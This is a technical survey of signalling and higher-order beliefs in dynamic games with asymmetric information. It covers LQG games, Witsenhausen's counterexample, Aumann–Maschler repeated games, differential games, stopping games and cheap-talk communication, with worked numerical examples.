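# Signalling and higher-order beliefs in dynamic games where players hold different information

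## What changes when a second decision-maker knows something different

In a dynamic game with asymmetric information, two or more decision-makers act over time, affect one another's results, and have each seen things that the others have not. For example, a trader who knows what a company is worth buys its shares from dealers who do not. Rival firms choose their output every quarter without seeing each other's costs. A pursuer and an evader track each other through separate, imperfect sensors. An action in such a game changes the world directly and also gives the other players evidence about what the acting player knows. Game theorists call this second effect signalling.

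Actions give evidence of what a player knows, so each player has reason to care what the others believe. A player's probability distribution over the unknown facts is a first-order belief. A belief about another player's first-order belief is a second-order belief, and so on, with no obvious end. Game theorists have worked on this since the 1960s, control engineers since a famous example of 1968, and macroeconomists since the early 1980s, when Robert Townsend studied investors who must forecast the forecasts of others. It is easiest to start with a problem that avoids this difficulty because it has only one decision-maker, who has one noisy instrument.

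### One controller

The standard model in control engineering is the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem, LQG for short: linear dynamics, quadratic costs, normally distributed noise. In its simplest form a single number x, the state, moves according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

where u(t) is the controller's input, a and b are known constants, and w(t) is a random shock. The controller cannot see x. It sees a measurement y(t) = x(t) + v(t), where v(t) is instrument noise, and in each period it pays q·x² + r·u². It therefore wants to hold the state near zero without spending much effort.

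The controller's best estimate of the state, z, comes from the Kalman filter, a recursion that Rudolf Kalman published in 1960:

z(t+1) = a·z(t) + b·u(t) + L(t)·[y(t) − z(t)]

The bracket is the surprise in the latest measurement, and the gain L(t) determines how far the estimate moves in response. If the current estimate has error variance P and the instrument noise has variance V, the filter corrects the estimate by a share P/(P+V) of the surprise, then multiplies the result by a to carry it forward. With P and V both equal to 1, the share is one half, so a controller that expected 0 and reads 2 revises its estimate to 1.

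Now subtract the filter equation from the state equation. Writing e for the error x − z,

e(t+1) = [a − L(t)]·e(t) + w(t) − L(t)·v(t)

The input u cancels out of the estimation error because the controller knows what it did and adds the same b·u(t) to its estimate as was added to the state. It can therefore work out the accuracy of all its future estimates before the first measurement arrives, and its choice of u does not affect that accuracy.

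This also solves the control half of the problem. The error of a Kalman filter is uncorrelated with the estimate z, so the expected value of x² equals the expected value of z² plus the error variance, which the controller cannot change. The controller therefore only has to minimise the expected sum of q·z² + r·u², and z follows the same kind of equation as x, with a different random shock. It can solve the problem as though it saw the state, obtain a rule u = −K·x, and replace x with z. Suppose one move is left and the cost is u² + (x + u)². The best move is −x/2 when the controller sees the state, so with an estimate of 1 it is −1/2, however accurate or inaccurate the instrument is.

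Separation means that estimating the state and choosing the control are independent problems. Certainty equivalence means that the best control is the full-information rule applied to the estimate. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* (2008) treats certainty equivalence as the stronger property and traces both to the neutrality of the LQG problem, which means that the quality of the information carried forward does not depend on the control policy.

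Many one-controller problems are not neutral. For example, a controller may not know b, the strength of its own input. An input of zero will never reveal b, so a controller with a long horizon may apply a larger input than it currently needs, to see how the system responds. Alexander Feldbaum described this dual role of control, acting and probing, in 1961. But because there is no other decision-maker, the probe informs only the controller's own later choices, and the controller remembers what input it applied and why.

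### A second player whose moves go unseen

Add a second player, with its own input and its own instrument:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b₁·u₁(t) + b₂·u₂(t) + w(t)

y₁(t) = x(t) + v₁(t) and y₂(t) = x(t) + v₂(t)

Each player sees only its own measurements and its own inputs. Guan, Shames and Summers (2026), in *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information*, work through the version in which the two players have exactly opposed aims. Player 1 enters its own input in its filter as before, and u₁ cancels from player 1's error. The rival's input u₂ does not cancel, because player 1 has no record of it. If player 2 follows a rule u₂ = −K₂·z₂, and player 1 knows the number K₂ but not the estimate z₂, player 1 has to put in a guess. The simplest guess, and the one Guan and colleagues adopt, is that the rival's estimate equals player 1's own. Player 1's filter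 is then

z₁(t+1) = (a − b₂K₂)·z₁(t) + b₁·u₁(t) + L₁(t)·[y₁(t) − z₁(t)]

and its error follows

e₁(t+1) = [a − b₂K₂ − L₁(t)]·e₁(t) + b₂K₂·e₂(t) + w(t) − L₁(t)·v₁(t)

Unlike in the one-controller case, player 1's estimation problem now includes player 2's rule K₂ and error e₂. How player 1 should interpret its measurements depends on how player 2 behaves, which depends on how player 2 interprets its own measurements, which in turn depends on K₁. Estimation and control therefore need a joint solution, and separation no longer holds.

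The same equations give player 1 an incentive to influence player 2's beliefs. If player 1 departs from its usual rule at one date and adds a small extra push δ, the state moves by b₁δ. In the one-controller problem, the estimate would move by the same amount. Here player 2's estimate does not move, because its filter contains only the input it expects from player 1. The estimate is now off by a further b₁δ, and player 2 acts on it while its own measurements gradually reduce the error. Player 1 can take the resulting change in u₂ into account when deciding whether to add the push. The signalling incentive is this gain from choosing an action partly for its effect on what others will believe. In equilibrium, player 2 anticipates this, so player 1 does not systematically fool player 2, but both players' rules still differ from what they would be without the incentive.

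Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, shows that the incentive disappears when no player's actions can affect the others' signals, and the ordinary LQG conditions for fixed information then hold again. Guan and colleagues note that player 1 also faces the one-controller problem again if the rival's effort is penalised so heavily that the rival does nothing.

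To predict u₂, player 1 still needs an estimate of z₂, which is itself an estimate. Using z₁ instead is a shortcut, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that it belongs to the most restrictive of their assumptions. They justify it by tractability and by numerical evidence that a few low-order beliefs approximate the higher ones well. A small example shows some of what the shortcut leaves out.

### Estimating an estimate

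The state is drawn once from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each player sees the state plus independent noise, also with variance 1. Player 1 observes 2 and, by the halving rule above, estimates the state at 1.

Player 2 estimates the state by halving its own reading. Player 1 expects that reading to be 1, since the noise in it averages zero, and so expects player 2's estimate to be 0.5. The shortcut would have given 1. Player 1 can also form an expectation of player 2's expectation of player 1's estimate. Player 2 halves its reading to estimate the state and halves it again to predict player 1's estimate, so player 1 expects that prediction to be 0.25. Each further level halves the figure again, and the sequence approaches 0, the mean that both players held before seeing their readings. Economists call these nested quantities higher-order expectations.

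This is consistent with the law of iterated expectations, which says that the estimate one person expects to hold after learning more equals the estimate that person holds now. Suppose player 1, whose first reading was 2, will take a second reading tomorrow with the same noise. Tomorrow's estimate will be the sum of the two readings divided by three. Player 1 expects the second reading to be 1, so it expects tomorrow's estimate to be (2 + 1)/3 = 1, the same as today's. If it expected any other figure, it would have reason to change its estimate now.

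The law works there because tomorrow's information includes today's. When two people have separate readings, neither person's information includes the other's, so each expectation discounts the evidence again. Even with two players, player 1 would expect player 2's estimate to be 1 again if player 2 saw both readings. Several of the tractable models in this field rely on a similar arrangement, where one player knows everything the other knows or all players reason from a shared public record.

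In the one-shot example, the endless hierarchy of beliefs causes no difficulty because every level is a fixed multiple of the single reading 2. This usually stops being true over many periods. Player 2's estimate at the tenth date is a weighted sum of many readings, which partly reflect past inputs of player 1 that player 2 had to guess. To follow that estimate, player 1 needs running estimates of both z₂ and x. Player 2 then needs a running estimate of player 1's estimate of z₂, and each round of best replies enlarges the estimator again. When best play depends on beliefs of every order, so that no finite list of estimates is enough, the players face an infinite regress.

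Signalling and the belief hierarchy often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, investors who are each too small to move a price may still have to forecast one another's forecasts, but none of them gains by trying to mislead the rest. Witsenhausen's problem, described below, has strong signalling and almost no hierarchy.

### Types, hierarchies and equilibrium

In papers of 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi proposed a way to write such games down without listing beliefs level by level. Each player has a type, a variable that summarises their private information. Chance draws all the types from a joint distribution that everybody knows. Each player learns only their own type and conditions on it to form beliefs about the others. In the Gaussian example, player 1's type is the reading 2, and anyone can use that number and the common distribution to compute the whole hierarchy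 of beliefs, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on.

In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir supplied the missing argument that Harsanyi's shorthand loses no generality in representing players' beliefs. They started from the full hierarchies, meaning complete and mutually consistent lists of a player's beliefs of every order, and built a single space of types that contains all of them. Harsanyi's assumption that all players start from one common distribution is still an extra restriction. The result is of limited practical help, because a type that encodes an arbitrary hierarchy can be an infinite object. Babichenko uses poker to illustrate one way to shorten the description. Instead of listing a player's beliefs about the opponents' hands, then about the opponents' beliefs, and so on, one can describe only what each player believes about the order of the shuffled deck and how that belief varies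 with the true order. The higher levels follow by combining these descriptions.

The usual solution concept for dynamic games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each player and a system of beliefs. The strategies must be best replies at every point given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The definition is unavoidably circular because what an action reveals depends on who would take it, and players take into account what an action would reveal when they decide whether to take it.

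Suppose an established firm has either low or high costs, and a rival will enter the market only if it thinks high costs are more than 60 per cent likely. A high-cost firm loses 3 in profit if it copies the low-cost firm's price, and keeping the rival out is worth 5 to it. If the rival initially thinks high costs are 50 per cent likely, both types of firm can charge the same low price. The rival then learns nothing from the price and stays out. This is called pooling. If the rival starts at 70 per cent, it would enter under pooling. To keep it out, a low-cost firm has to cut its price until copying would cost a high-cost firm more than 5. If the low-cost firm finds that cut worthwhile, it gives up some profit and the rival can infer from the price that its costs are low. This is called separating play.

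An equilibrium must also specify what the rival believes after seeing a price that neither type would charge. Bayes' rule can't determine this belief, because applying it would mean dividing by zero, and different beliefs can support different equilibria. Noisy continuous signals largely remove this problem. Babichenko points out that in his Gaussian games, a deviation changes how likely an opponent is to see each observation but never produces one that was impossible before, so Bayes' rule always applies.

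### Witsenhausen's problem

It would be natural to conclude that the whole subject comes from rivalry. Hans Witsenhausen's counterexample of 1968 refutes this with two agents who share a single goal. The state starts at x₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first agent sees x₀ exactly and adds an input u₁. The second agent sees the result through noise of variance 1 and subtracts an input u₂:

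x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + v

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

Both agents want to minimise the expected value of k²·u₁² + x₂². The first agent has perfect information but is penalised for its move, u₁, while the second has imperfect information and moves without penalty. *Review of the Witsenhausen Problem* (Ho, 2008) describes the set-up as an ordinary two-step control problem, except that the controller has forgotten at the second step what it knew at the first.

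All the cost in Witsenhausen's problem comes from what the second agent does not know. With memory, the second agent would know x₀, so the first would do nothing, the second would subtract x₀, and the cost would be zero. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, prove that memory also brings the cost to zero in a chain of any length when the cost includes only the final state and the effort before the last step.

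The standard test case has k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first agent cancels the state completely, the expected cost is k²σ² = 1. If it does nothing, the second agent must estimate a state of variance 25 through noise of variance 1, and the expected cost is 25/26, or about 0.9615. The best linear rule costs 0.96, which the agents can achieve by having the first agent remove either about 4 per cent of the state or about 96 per cent. Zhu and Başar show that when kσ equals the standard deviation of the noise, as it does here, the best linear rule saves a fraction k⁴ of the cost of doing nothing, which is only 0.16 per cent in this case.

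In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first agent moves the state to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second agent then only has to decide between two values ten units apart, rather than estimate a number that could lie anywhere. Because the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the second agent almost never errs. Nearly all the cost comes from the first agent's effort, and Ho gives the total as 0.4042. Moving the points in to about ±4 shortens the average move and still leaves them eight standard deviations apart. With the best spacing, Zhu and Başar find a cost of about 0.3648, which is 62 per cent less than that of the best linear rule.

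Two levels are not optimal. Adding levels shortens the first agent's moves but makes the levels easier for the second agent to confuse, and engineers spent thirty years looking for the best compromise. In 2001 Lee, Lau and Ho reached an objective value of 0.1673 with a seven-step staircase. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) compares its own method against this result. Kron, Gattami and colleagues lowered the value to 0.16692462 in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2012). Tseng's solver, from *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (2019), reaches 0.166897 with a rule very close to the best one then known, which dates from 2017. The improvements since 2001 are in the fourth decimal place, which suggests that little improvement remains.

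| First agent's rule (k = 0.2, σ = 5) | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Cancel the state completely | 1.0000 |
| Do nothing | 0.9615 |
| Best linear rule | 0.9600 |
| Two points at ±5 | 0.4042 |
| Two points, best spacing | 0.3648 |
| Seven-step staircase | 0.1673 |
| Best value now known | 0.1669 |
| Do nothing, if the second agent knew x₀ | 0 |

No one has a formula for the optimal rule, and *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) explains why. It proves that the linear rule is optimal for every k when σ is at most 1/2. For larger σ, the linear rule is optimal only if k reaches a threshold, which rises toward 2 as σ grows. Linear rules are therefore optimal when the state varies little or when effort is heavily penalized. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, roughly ten times the standard k, so the standard case lies deep in the region where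 the optimal rule is nonlinear.

Throughout the nonlinear region, the optimal rule is also "not tame", a term from geometry. As x₀ grows, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ keeps swinging between different values and never approaches a limit. No function from a very broad class of well-behaved formulas can exactly reproduce the optimal rule far from zero, although the numerical staircases are evidently good approximations.

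Two lessons carry over to problems with rivalry. First, signalling does not require a conflict of interest, since the first agent here incurs a control cost to distort the state, solely to be understood. Second, linear rules need not be optimal, even when the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise normal. Ho adds that the linear pair of rules is nonetheless an equilibrium. Each agent's best reply to the other's linear rule is also linear, so neither can do better by changing its rule alone, yet the pair's cost is almost six times that of the best rules known. Most of the solvable models with many periods are solved for a linear equilibrium, in which each action is a linear function of the player's signals or estimates, but such an equilibrium need not be the only one or a good one.

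Longer chains complicate even the choice among linear rules. With three agents in a row and the standard numbers, Zhu and Başar find three candidate plans: cancel the state at the start, leave nearly everything to the last agent, or relay, with the first two agents sharing the work. Relaying gives the lowest loss, about 0.90, but only when the initial variance is between roughly 21.9 and 28.2. Outside that range, the best linear plan switches abruptly to one of the others. They also prove that, however long the chain, linear signalling does practically no better than doing nothing once the initial variance is very large.

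Başar finds that missing information is only one of the reasons the best rules in Witsenhausen's problem are nonlinear. He keeps the two agents and the noisy channel but changes the cost function, so that the second agent has to estimate the original x₀ and the first is penalized for the size of the signal it sends. The best rules are then linear, because the new cost function doesn't contain the product of the two agents' decisions that appears in Witsenhausen's.

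His more surprising result is that the problem becomes simpler when the players are opposed. The information is the same as in Witsenhausen's problem, and the second player still minimises its estimation error, but the first player now tries to maximise that error, less a penalty for its own effort. This game has exactly one saddle point, a pair of rules from which neither player gains by departing, and both rules are linear. If the second player multiplies its reading by λ, the first player's best reply is to multiply the state by k²/(k² − (1 − λ)²), which is greater than 1. (Başar prints this factor with a minus sign, apparently a slip, but the equation that determines λ is the same either way.) With the standard numbers, λ is about 0.964 and the first player exaggerates the state by about 3.4 per cent. A plausible reason for the simplicity is that a staircase rule would make the second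 player's task easier, which the first player wants to avoid. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal one is the hardest to estimate through normal noise, and a linear rule keeps a normal state normal.

Başar extends these problems to the case where the first player sees x₀ only through noise. The solutions stay linear wherever they were linear before, but they are not certainty-equivalent, so the players cannot find them by solving the noiseless problem and inserting estimates.

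For players whose aims are neither identical nor opposed, he reports a unique linear equilibrium when later movers receive all the earlier movers' measurements but do not see their actions. Seeing the actions as well would be redundant, since the measurements and the known rules already determine them. This redundancy makes no difference in a team, but it allows additional equilibria in a game.

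## One informed player: how much to reveal through play

In reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied a negotiator who holds a secret and faces the same opponent repeatedly. Acting on the secret brings an immediate gain but reveals some of the secret, which the opponent can use in later rounds. In their model, the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs are very simple for a game with signalling. The negotiator knows everything, including the odds that the opponent assigns to each possible secret. In equilibrium both players can compute how those odds change, so they only have to track a single probability distribution.

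### The repeated game

In the game described by Renault (2018) in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, chance picks one of several payoff matrices of the same size, with probabilities that both players know, and only player 1 learns which. The players use that same matrix in every round. Player 1 chooses a row while player 2 chooses a column, and both then see the two choices. Player 2 does not see the payoff, which could reveal the matrix. The game is zero-sum, so player 1 wants a high long-run average payoff and player 2 wants a low one.

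The payoff matrix is either A or B. Player 1 knows which, and player 2 assigns probability p to A. If player 1 ignores this information and plays the same way in either state, the two are in effect playing the average matrix p·A + (1 − p)·B. Player 1 can therefore always secure the minimax value of that matrix, u(p).

Player 1 can sometimes do better by letting an early move depend partly on the state, which shifts player 2's belief, and then revealing nothing more. The law of iterated expectations requires the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, to average to the old one. The splitting lemma shows that player 1 can produce any distribution of beliefs with this average. To produce the belief q with probability λ, player 1 sends a particular signal with probability λq/p in state A and λ(1 − q)/(1 − p) in state B. Player 1 sends the signal by choosing a row, or a short sequence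 of rows if there are more signals than rows.

Once the belief is q, player 1 can secure u(q) in every later round. Over the long run, player 1 can therefore secure any weighted average of values of u, as long as the corresponding beliefs average to p under the same weights. The best of these averages is the value at p of the smallest concave function that is never below u. Game theorists write this function as cav u, and its graph is like a string pulled tight over the graph of u.

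Two small games from Renault show the extremes of full concealment and full revelation. If A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) and B has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), then u(p) = p(1 − p). This is already concave, so player 1 should conceal everything, which earns 1/4 per round when p = 1/2. Playing Top in A and Bottom in B would reveal the game, earning 1/2 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If instead A has rows (0, 0) and (0, −1) and B has rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0), then u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is negative whenever 0 < p < 1. Its concave cover is zero, and player 1 can reach zero by playing Top in A and Bottom in B from the start, even though this reveals the game to player 2.

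Aumann and Maschler proved that player 1 cannot do better than cav u(p) in the long run. In each round, the amount by which player 1's choice of row depends on the state equals the expected movement of player 2's belief. But the belief can't keep moving forever, because it has to stay between 0 and 1 and its expected change is always zero. After enough rounds, player 1 must therefore be playing almost identically in both states. Player 2 can then hold the payoff close to u at the current belief by playing the best mix of columns for the current average matrix. The average of u over all the beliefs that might be reached is at most cav u(p). *“Cav u” and the Dual Game* proves the same theorem using convex duality.

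### A secret worth half revealing

In the standard example, the two states are equally likely. State A has rows (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2), and state B has rows (0, 4, −2) and (0, 4, 2).

If player 1 reveals the state, player 2 chooses the middle column in A and the left column in B, so player 1 gets 0 in both states. If player 1 conceals it, player 2 faces the average matrix, where both rows are (2, 2, 0), and chooses the right column, so player 1 again gets 0.

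Player 1's best plan is to choose a row at random at the start and play it forever. In state A, player 1 chooses Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4. In state B the probabilities are reversed. Each row has an overall probability of 1/2, and seeing Top raises player 2's probability of A from 1/2 to 3/4. At that belief the average matrix has rows (3, 1, 1) and (3, 1, −1), so Top guarantees player 1 an average payoff of 1. Against Top, the middle column gives player 1 a payoff of 0 in A and 4 in B, and the right column gives 2 in A and −2 in B. Both average to 1 when A has probability 3/4. By symmetry, player 1 also earns 1 after Bottom.

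The shape of u explains why this works. The value u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4 − 4p and |4p − 2|, so its graph is M-shaped, with peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 and a dip to 0 at p = 1/2. The string over the M runs flat between the peaks. From any prior between 1/4 and 3/4, player 1 should move the belief to 1/4 or 3/4 and leave it there.

Renault also bounds how quickly the value of a T-round game approaches this limit. The value never rises as T grows, never falls below cav u, and exceeds cav u by at most M·Σ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ))/√T, where M is the largest absolute payoff and the sum runs over the states. In the example the bound is 4/√T, which is 0.4 for a hundred rounds and 0.04 for ten thousand.

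The example converges much faster than that. The one-round game is worth 2, because player 1 can use the secret openly when no later round follows. In the two-round game, let d be the probability of Top in state A minus its probability in state B. The first round is then worth 2d and the second 2 − 2d, so player 1 averages 1 whatever d is. The value cannot rise as rounds are added or fall below 1, so it is exactly 1 for any game of two or more rounds.

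### Playing safe without knowing the opponent's plan

In the argument for the upper limit, player 2 updates a belief by Bayes' rule, which requires knowing how player 1 randomises. If player 1 uses a different plan from the one player 2 assumes, that belief may be badly wrong. A safe strategy for player 2 therefore can't depend on beliefs about player 1's plan. David Blackwell's 1956 theory of approachability provides such a strategy.

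Player 2 uses the observed rows and columns to keep two running averages of what it would have paid per round so far, one if the state were A and one if it were B. The straight line that touches cav u at the prior gives a ceiling for each average. In the example that line is flat at height 1, so both ceilings are 1. Whenever an average is above its ceiling, player 2 treats the two excesses as the odds of A and B, averages the two states' matrices using those odds, and plays the best mix of columns for the result. If only the average for A is above its ceiling, player 2 plays the middle column, which pays nothing in A. If both averages are above their ceilings by the same amount, it plays the right column, where a payment of 2 in one state always comes with a gain of 2 in the other.

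This pulls both averages back toward their ceilings, however player 1 behaves. In the example, player 2 expects to pay at most 1 + 8/√T per round, whichever state is true. Elon Kohlberg proved in 1975 that the strategy is optimal in the repeated game. A player can therefore play well against an informed opponent, at least in some games, without inferring what that opponent knows.

The theorem depends on player 1 knowing player 2's initial belief. *A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* studies a game in which player 1 knows the matrix but is uncertain about player 2's beliefs. This second-order uncertainty is enough to make the Aumann–Maschler results fail. In general the game has no value, because player 1 can secure less than the lowest payoff player 2 can hold it to. The theorem also depends on how payoffs are evaluated over time. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025)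 replace the long-run average with other payoffs that depend only on the distant future of play. Player 1 can still secure the concave cover of the non-revealing value, but they give an example in which player 2 cannot hold the payoff down to it.

### Continuous time and the curvature of the value

In a pursuit or a landing, the players' moves also change a physical state x, so when to reveal information becomes as important as how much to reveal. Pierre Cardaliaguet extended the theory to such games, called differential games, in 2007. Both players see x and each other's controls, but only player 1 knows which of several cost functions applies. Player 1 now usually minimises, so the value is convex in the belief instead of concave.

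The value V(t, x, p) depends on time, state and public belief. Cardaliaguet later characterised it by a single equation,

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∂V/∂x, p), λ_min(∂²V/∂p²) } = 0

with V at the final time equal to the average final cost under p. H combines the running cost with the effect of the state's movement on V, when both players play their best on the averaged costs and nobody uses the secret. Setting ∂V/∂t + H to zero gives the ordinary equation for a differential game without private information. The other term, λ_min, is the smallest curvature of V in any direction in which the belief can move. V may have kinks, so the equation holds in a generalised sense.

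Neither term can be negative, and at least one is zero at every point. Where V is strictly curved in p, splitting the belief would raise player 1's expected cost, because the average of a convex function over the new beliefs exceeds its value at the old one. Player 1 then hides the secret and the ordinary equation holds. Where ∂V/∂t + H is positive, hiding would give player 1 an expected cost above V, so V must be flat in some direction. Splitting the belief along a flat stretch leaves the expected cost unchanged, and player 1 reveals just enough to move the belief to the ends of the stretch.

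In 2009 Cardaliaguet and Catherine Rainer removed the moving state and described the belief's path directly. The value is the lowest expected total of H(t, p(t)) over all random belief paths that start at the prior and have zero expected change. If H does not vary with time, one split at the start is enough, as in the repeated game. If the costs change over time so that the flat stretch widens, the belief can follow one end of it and occasionally jump to the other, so player 1 reveals the secret gradually. In 2012 Christine Grün extended this description to games in which random noise also moves the state.

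The curvature condition arises because one player knows more than the other. *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (Wu, 2025) studies a game in which neither player knows the starting position. A public signal reveals the current state once the system reaches a target set, and until then both players learn from the absence of a signal. Neither has private information to hide, so the value solves an ordinary equation without the curvature condition.

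### Hiding a target

Hexner's homing game of 1979 was solved by hand, decades before the general theory. In the game, an evader heads for one of two targets, and a pursuer does not know which. *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player* (Ghimire, Xu and Ren, 2026) uses a version in which the evader's final cost is its own squared distance from the true target minus the pursuer's, so the pursuer also wants to end up at the target. Each player controls its own acceleration, is penalised for effort, and sees where the other is.

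The evader does best to fly the same course whichever target is the true one until a critical time, then turn toward the true target. With targets at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a game of length 1, the critical time is about 0.5. While the evader hides its target, both players must steer toward a point between the two. Effort in the direction that separates the targets is penalized a quarter as heavily for the evader as for the pursuer, so early on hiding hurts the pursuer more. Near the end it hurts the evader more, because too little time remains to correct the course.

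Few games have a solution this tidy, so Ghimire and colleagues built a solver for games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and a small number of types. It works on a discrete version of the value function,

V(k, x, p) = min E[ max { V(k+1, x′, p′) + τ·ℓ(u, v) } ]

where k counts time steps of length τ, and x′ and p′ are the next state and belief. The minimum runs over player 1's plans, one for each type, and the maximum over player 2's control v. The term ℓ is the running cost. Player 1 could in principle randomise over infinitely many controls u. But with I possible types, an optimal plan never needs to mix more than I of them at any point, because any point on the lower cover of a function of I probabilities is an average of at most I points on its graph. For two types that means two controls, just as the repeated game needed two rows. The uninformed player may need I + 1.

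This turns the game into a tree with I branches at each step. With the signalling probabilities fixed, each branch is an ordinary linear-quadratic game with averaged costs, which the solver handles by the standard backward recursion. It then adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent and repeats. With two types, ten steps give 1,024 end points, and each further step doubles that number.

On Hexner's game, the solver recovers the known solution and the critical time in under a minute, where an earlier method took five minutes on a laptop. Comparing against a known solution matters because gradient descent can settle on a plan that is only locally best. The other test is a drone with two possible landing zones and an attacker. This game has no fixed time for revealing the target, and the best plan depends on the positions and the current belief. When random disturbances hit the attacker's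 velocity, the drone gains by re-solving the rest of the game at every step, which takes 72 milliseconds on average. Over 1,600 runs, this lowered the drone's cost by an average of 0.105, with a standard deviation of 0.366, so it brought no benefit in many runs.

The solver computes only the informed player's strategy. Ghimire and colleagues leave the uninformed pursuer's strategy for later, because that problem makes less use of the linear-quadratic structure.

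### Knowing where the path will end

In the games so far, the secret is a fixed fact about the payoffs, and player 2 learns about it only from player 1's behaviour. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026), the secret is instead about the future. Both players watch a Brownian motion X, a continuous random walk, that starts between 0 and 1. The game ends at the latest when X reaches 0 or 1, and player 1 knows from the start which of the two X will reach first. For an uninformed observer, the probability that X reaches 1 first equals the current value of X.

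Either player may stop the game earlier. If player 1 stops when the path is at x, it pays player 2 f(x). If player 2 stops, it receives only g(x), which is smaller, so each player prefers the other to stop first. Both payments rise with x, so player 1 wants the path to go down.

If player 1 knows that the path will end at 0, it waits, since the payment tends to fall. If the path will end at 1, waiting for the end is expensive. Player 1 could avoid this by stopping at once, but if it always did so, not stopping would reveal that the path was heading for 0. In equilibrium, a player 1 who knows the path will end at 1 randomises, and after the start it stops only when X reaches a new maximum. Each time X reaches a new maximum and player 1 does not stop, player 2 becomes more convinced that the path will end at 0 and more willing to stop for the lower payment. Player 2 stops when X has fallen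 far enough below its running maximum.

This equilibrium avoids the usual problem of specifying beliefs after an action that no type would take, because Player 1's only visible action is to stop, which ends the game.

With f(x) = x and g(x) = αx, the solution is explicit. Player 2 stops when X falls to a fraction λ = (1 − √(1 − α))/α of its maximum. If α = 3/4 and the starting value is 1/2, then λ = 2/3, and a player 1 who knows that the path will end at 1 stops immediately with probability 3/8. If player 1 does not stop immediately, the probability that player 2 assigns to that ending drops from 50 to about 38 per cent.

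| Who knows where the path will end | Expected payment (α = 3/4, start at 1/2) |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 0.500 |
| Both players | 0.4375 |
| Player 1 only | 0.406 |

Foresight saves player 1 about 0.094, and a third of that comes from keeping it private. Privacy helps player 1 only on paths that end at 0, where a player 2 who knew the ending would stop at once and collect 0.375, but an uncertain player 2 waits and gets 0.3125 on average. On paths that end at 1, player 1 expects to pay 0.5 whether or not player 2 knows the ending. Bluffing on those paths does not reduce this amount, but it helps keep player 2 waiting on paths that end at 0.

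De Angelis and colleagues find that with quadratic payments, player 1 may also stay passive for a while. For some starting values, neither player acts until the path either falls to player 2's stopping level or climbs to a threshold at which player 1 begins to randomise.

### When interests differ without being opposed

In a zero-sum game that has a value, player 1 could announce its randomising rule in advance and lose nothing. If the players' interests differ without being completely opposed, being able to commit to such a rule can change the outcome for both players.

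*Dynamic signaling games with quadratic criteria under Nash and Stackelberg equilibria* (Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici, 2020) studies an encoder that sees a number m and sends a message to a decoder, which then chooses an action u. The decoder minimises (m − u)² and the encoder minimises (m − u − b)², so the encoder prefers an action below m by a fixed bias b. The message does not enter either player's objective and arrives without noise, a setting economists call cheap talk.

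If the encoder can commit to a code before it sees m, it reveals everything. The decoder will always choose the average value of m given the message, so the encoder's expected loss is the decoder's plus b², which doesn't depend on the code. Revealing m exactly therefore minimizes the expected loss of both.

Without commitment, full revelation is not an equilibrium. If the decoder took every message at face value, the encoder would understate m by b, the decoder would correct for this, and the encoder would understate further. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that in equilibrium the encoder reports only which of several intervals m lies in. Sarıtaş and colleagues show that the decoder's resulting actions must be more than 2|b| apart, since an encoder on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two corresponding actions.

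Suppose m is uniform between 0 and 1 and b is 0.1. The most informative equilibrium has two intervals that meet at 0.7, and the decoder responds with 0.35 or 0.85. The decoder's expected cost is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it learned nothing and 0 under commitment. The encoder also does worse without commitment, with a cost of 0.041 instead of 0.01. The intervals resemble the staircase rules in Witsenhausen's problem, but here the code is coarse because only coarse messages are credible, not because the channel is noisy.

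When the game is repeated with a new number at each stage, the last message must still be coarse, whatever happened earlier and whether or not the numbers are correlated. Knowing the past numbers gives the encoder at most a private source of randomness, which does not help. For independent numbers, Sarıtaş and colleagues prove that the messages at every stage are coarse if the one-stage game has a limit on the number of intervals and only finitely many equilibria with any given number of them.

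Golosov, Skreta, Tsyvinski and Wilson showed in 2014 that if the encoder reports on the same number repeatedly, the decoder can learn it exactly, provided the bias is small. Early messages sort the possible values into groups whose members lie far apart. A later message can then honestly reveal which member is the true value, because the encoder's bias is too small for it to gain by claiming a distant one. Under commitment, the encoder reveals everything at every stage in any case.

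Sarıtaş and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the channel and penalize the encoder by λ times the square of each signal it sends. For two stages and a state that follows m₁ = g·m₀ plus noise, useful communication stops once λ exceeds the larger of (1 + g²)·σ²(m₀)/σ²(w₀) and σ²(m₁)/σ²(w₁), where w₀ and w₁ are the channel noises. The factor 1 + g² appears because a message about a persistent state still helps the decoder one stage later. The cutoff is the same whether or not the encoder can commit, but the proof without commitment covers only linear rules. Below the cutoff, an encoder that can commit uses a linear code. Without commitment, for every λ there is an equilibrium in which the encoder sends nothing and the decoder ignores the channel.

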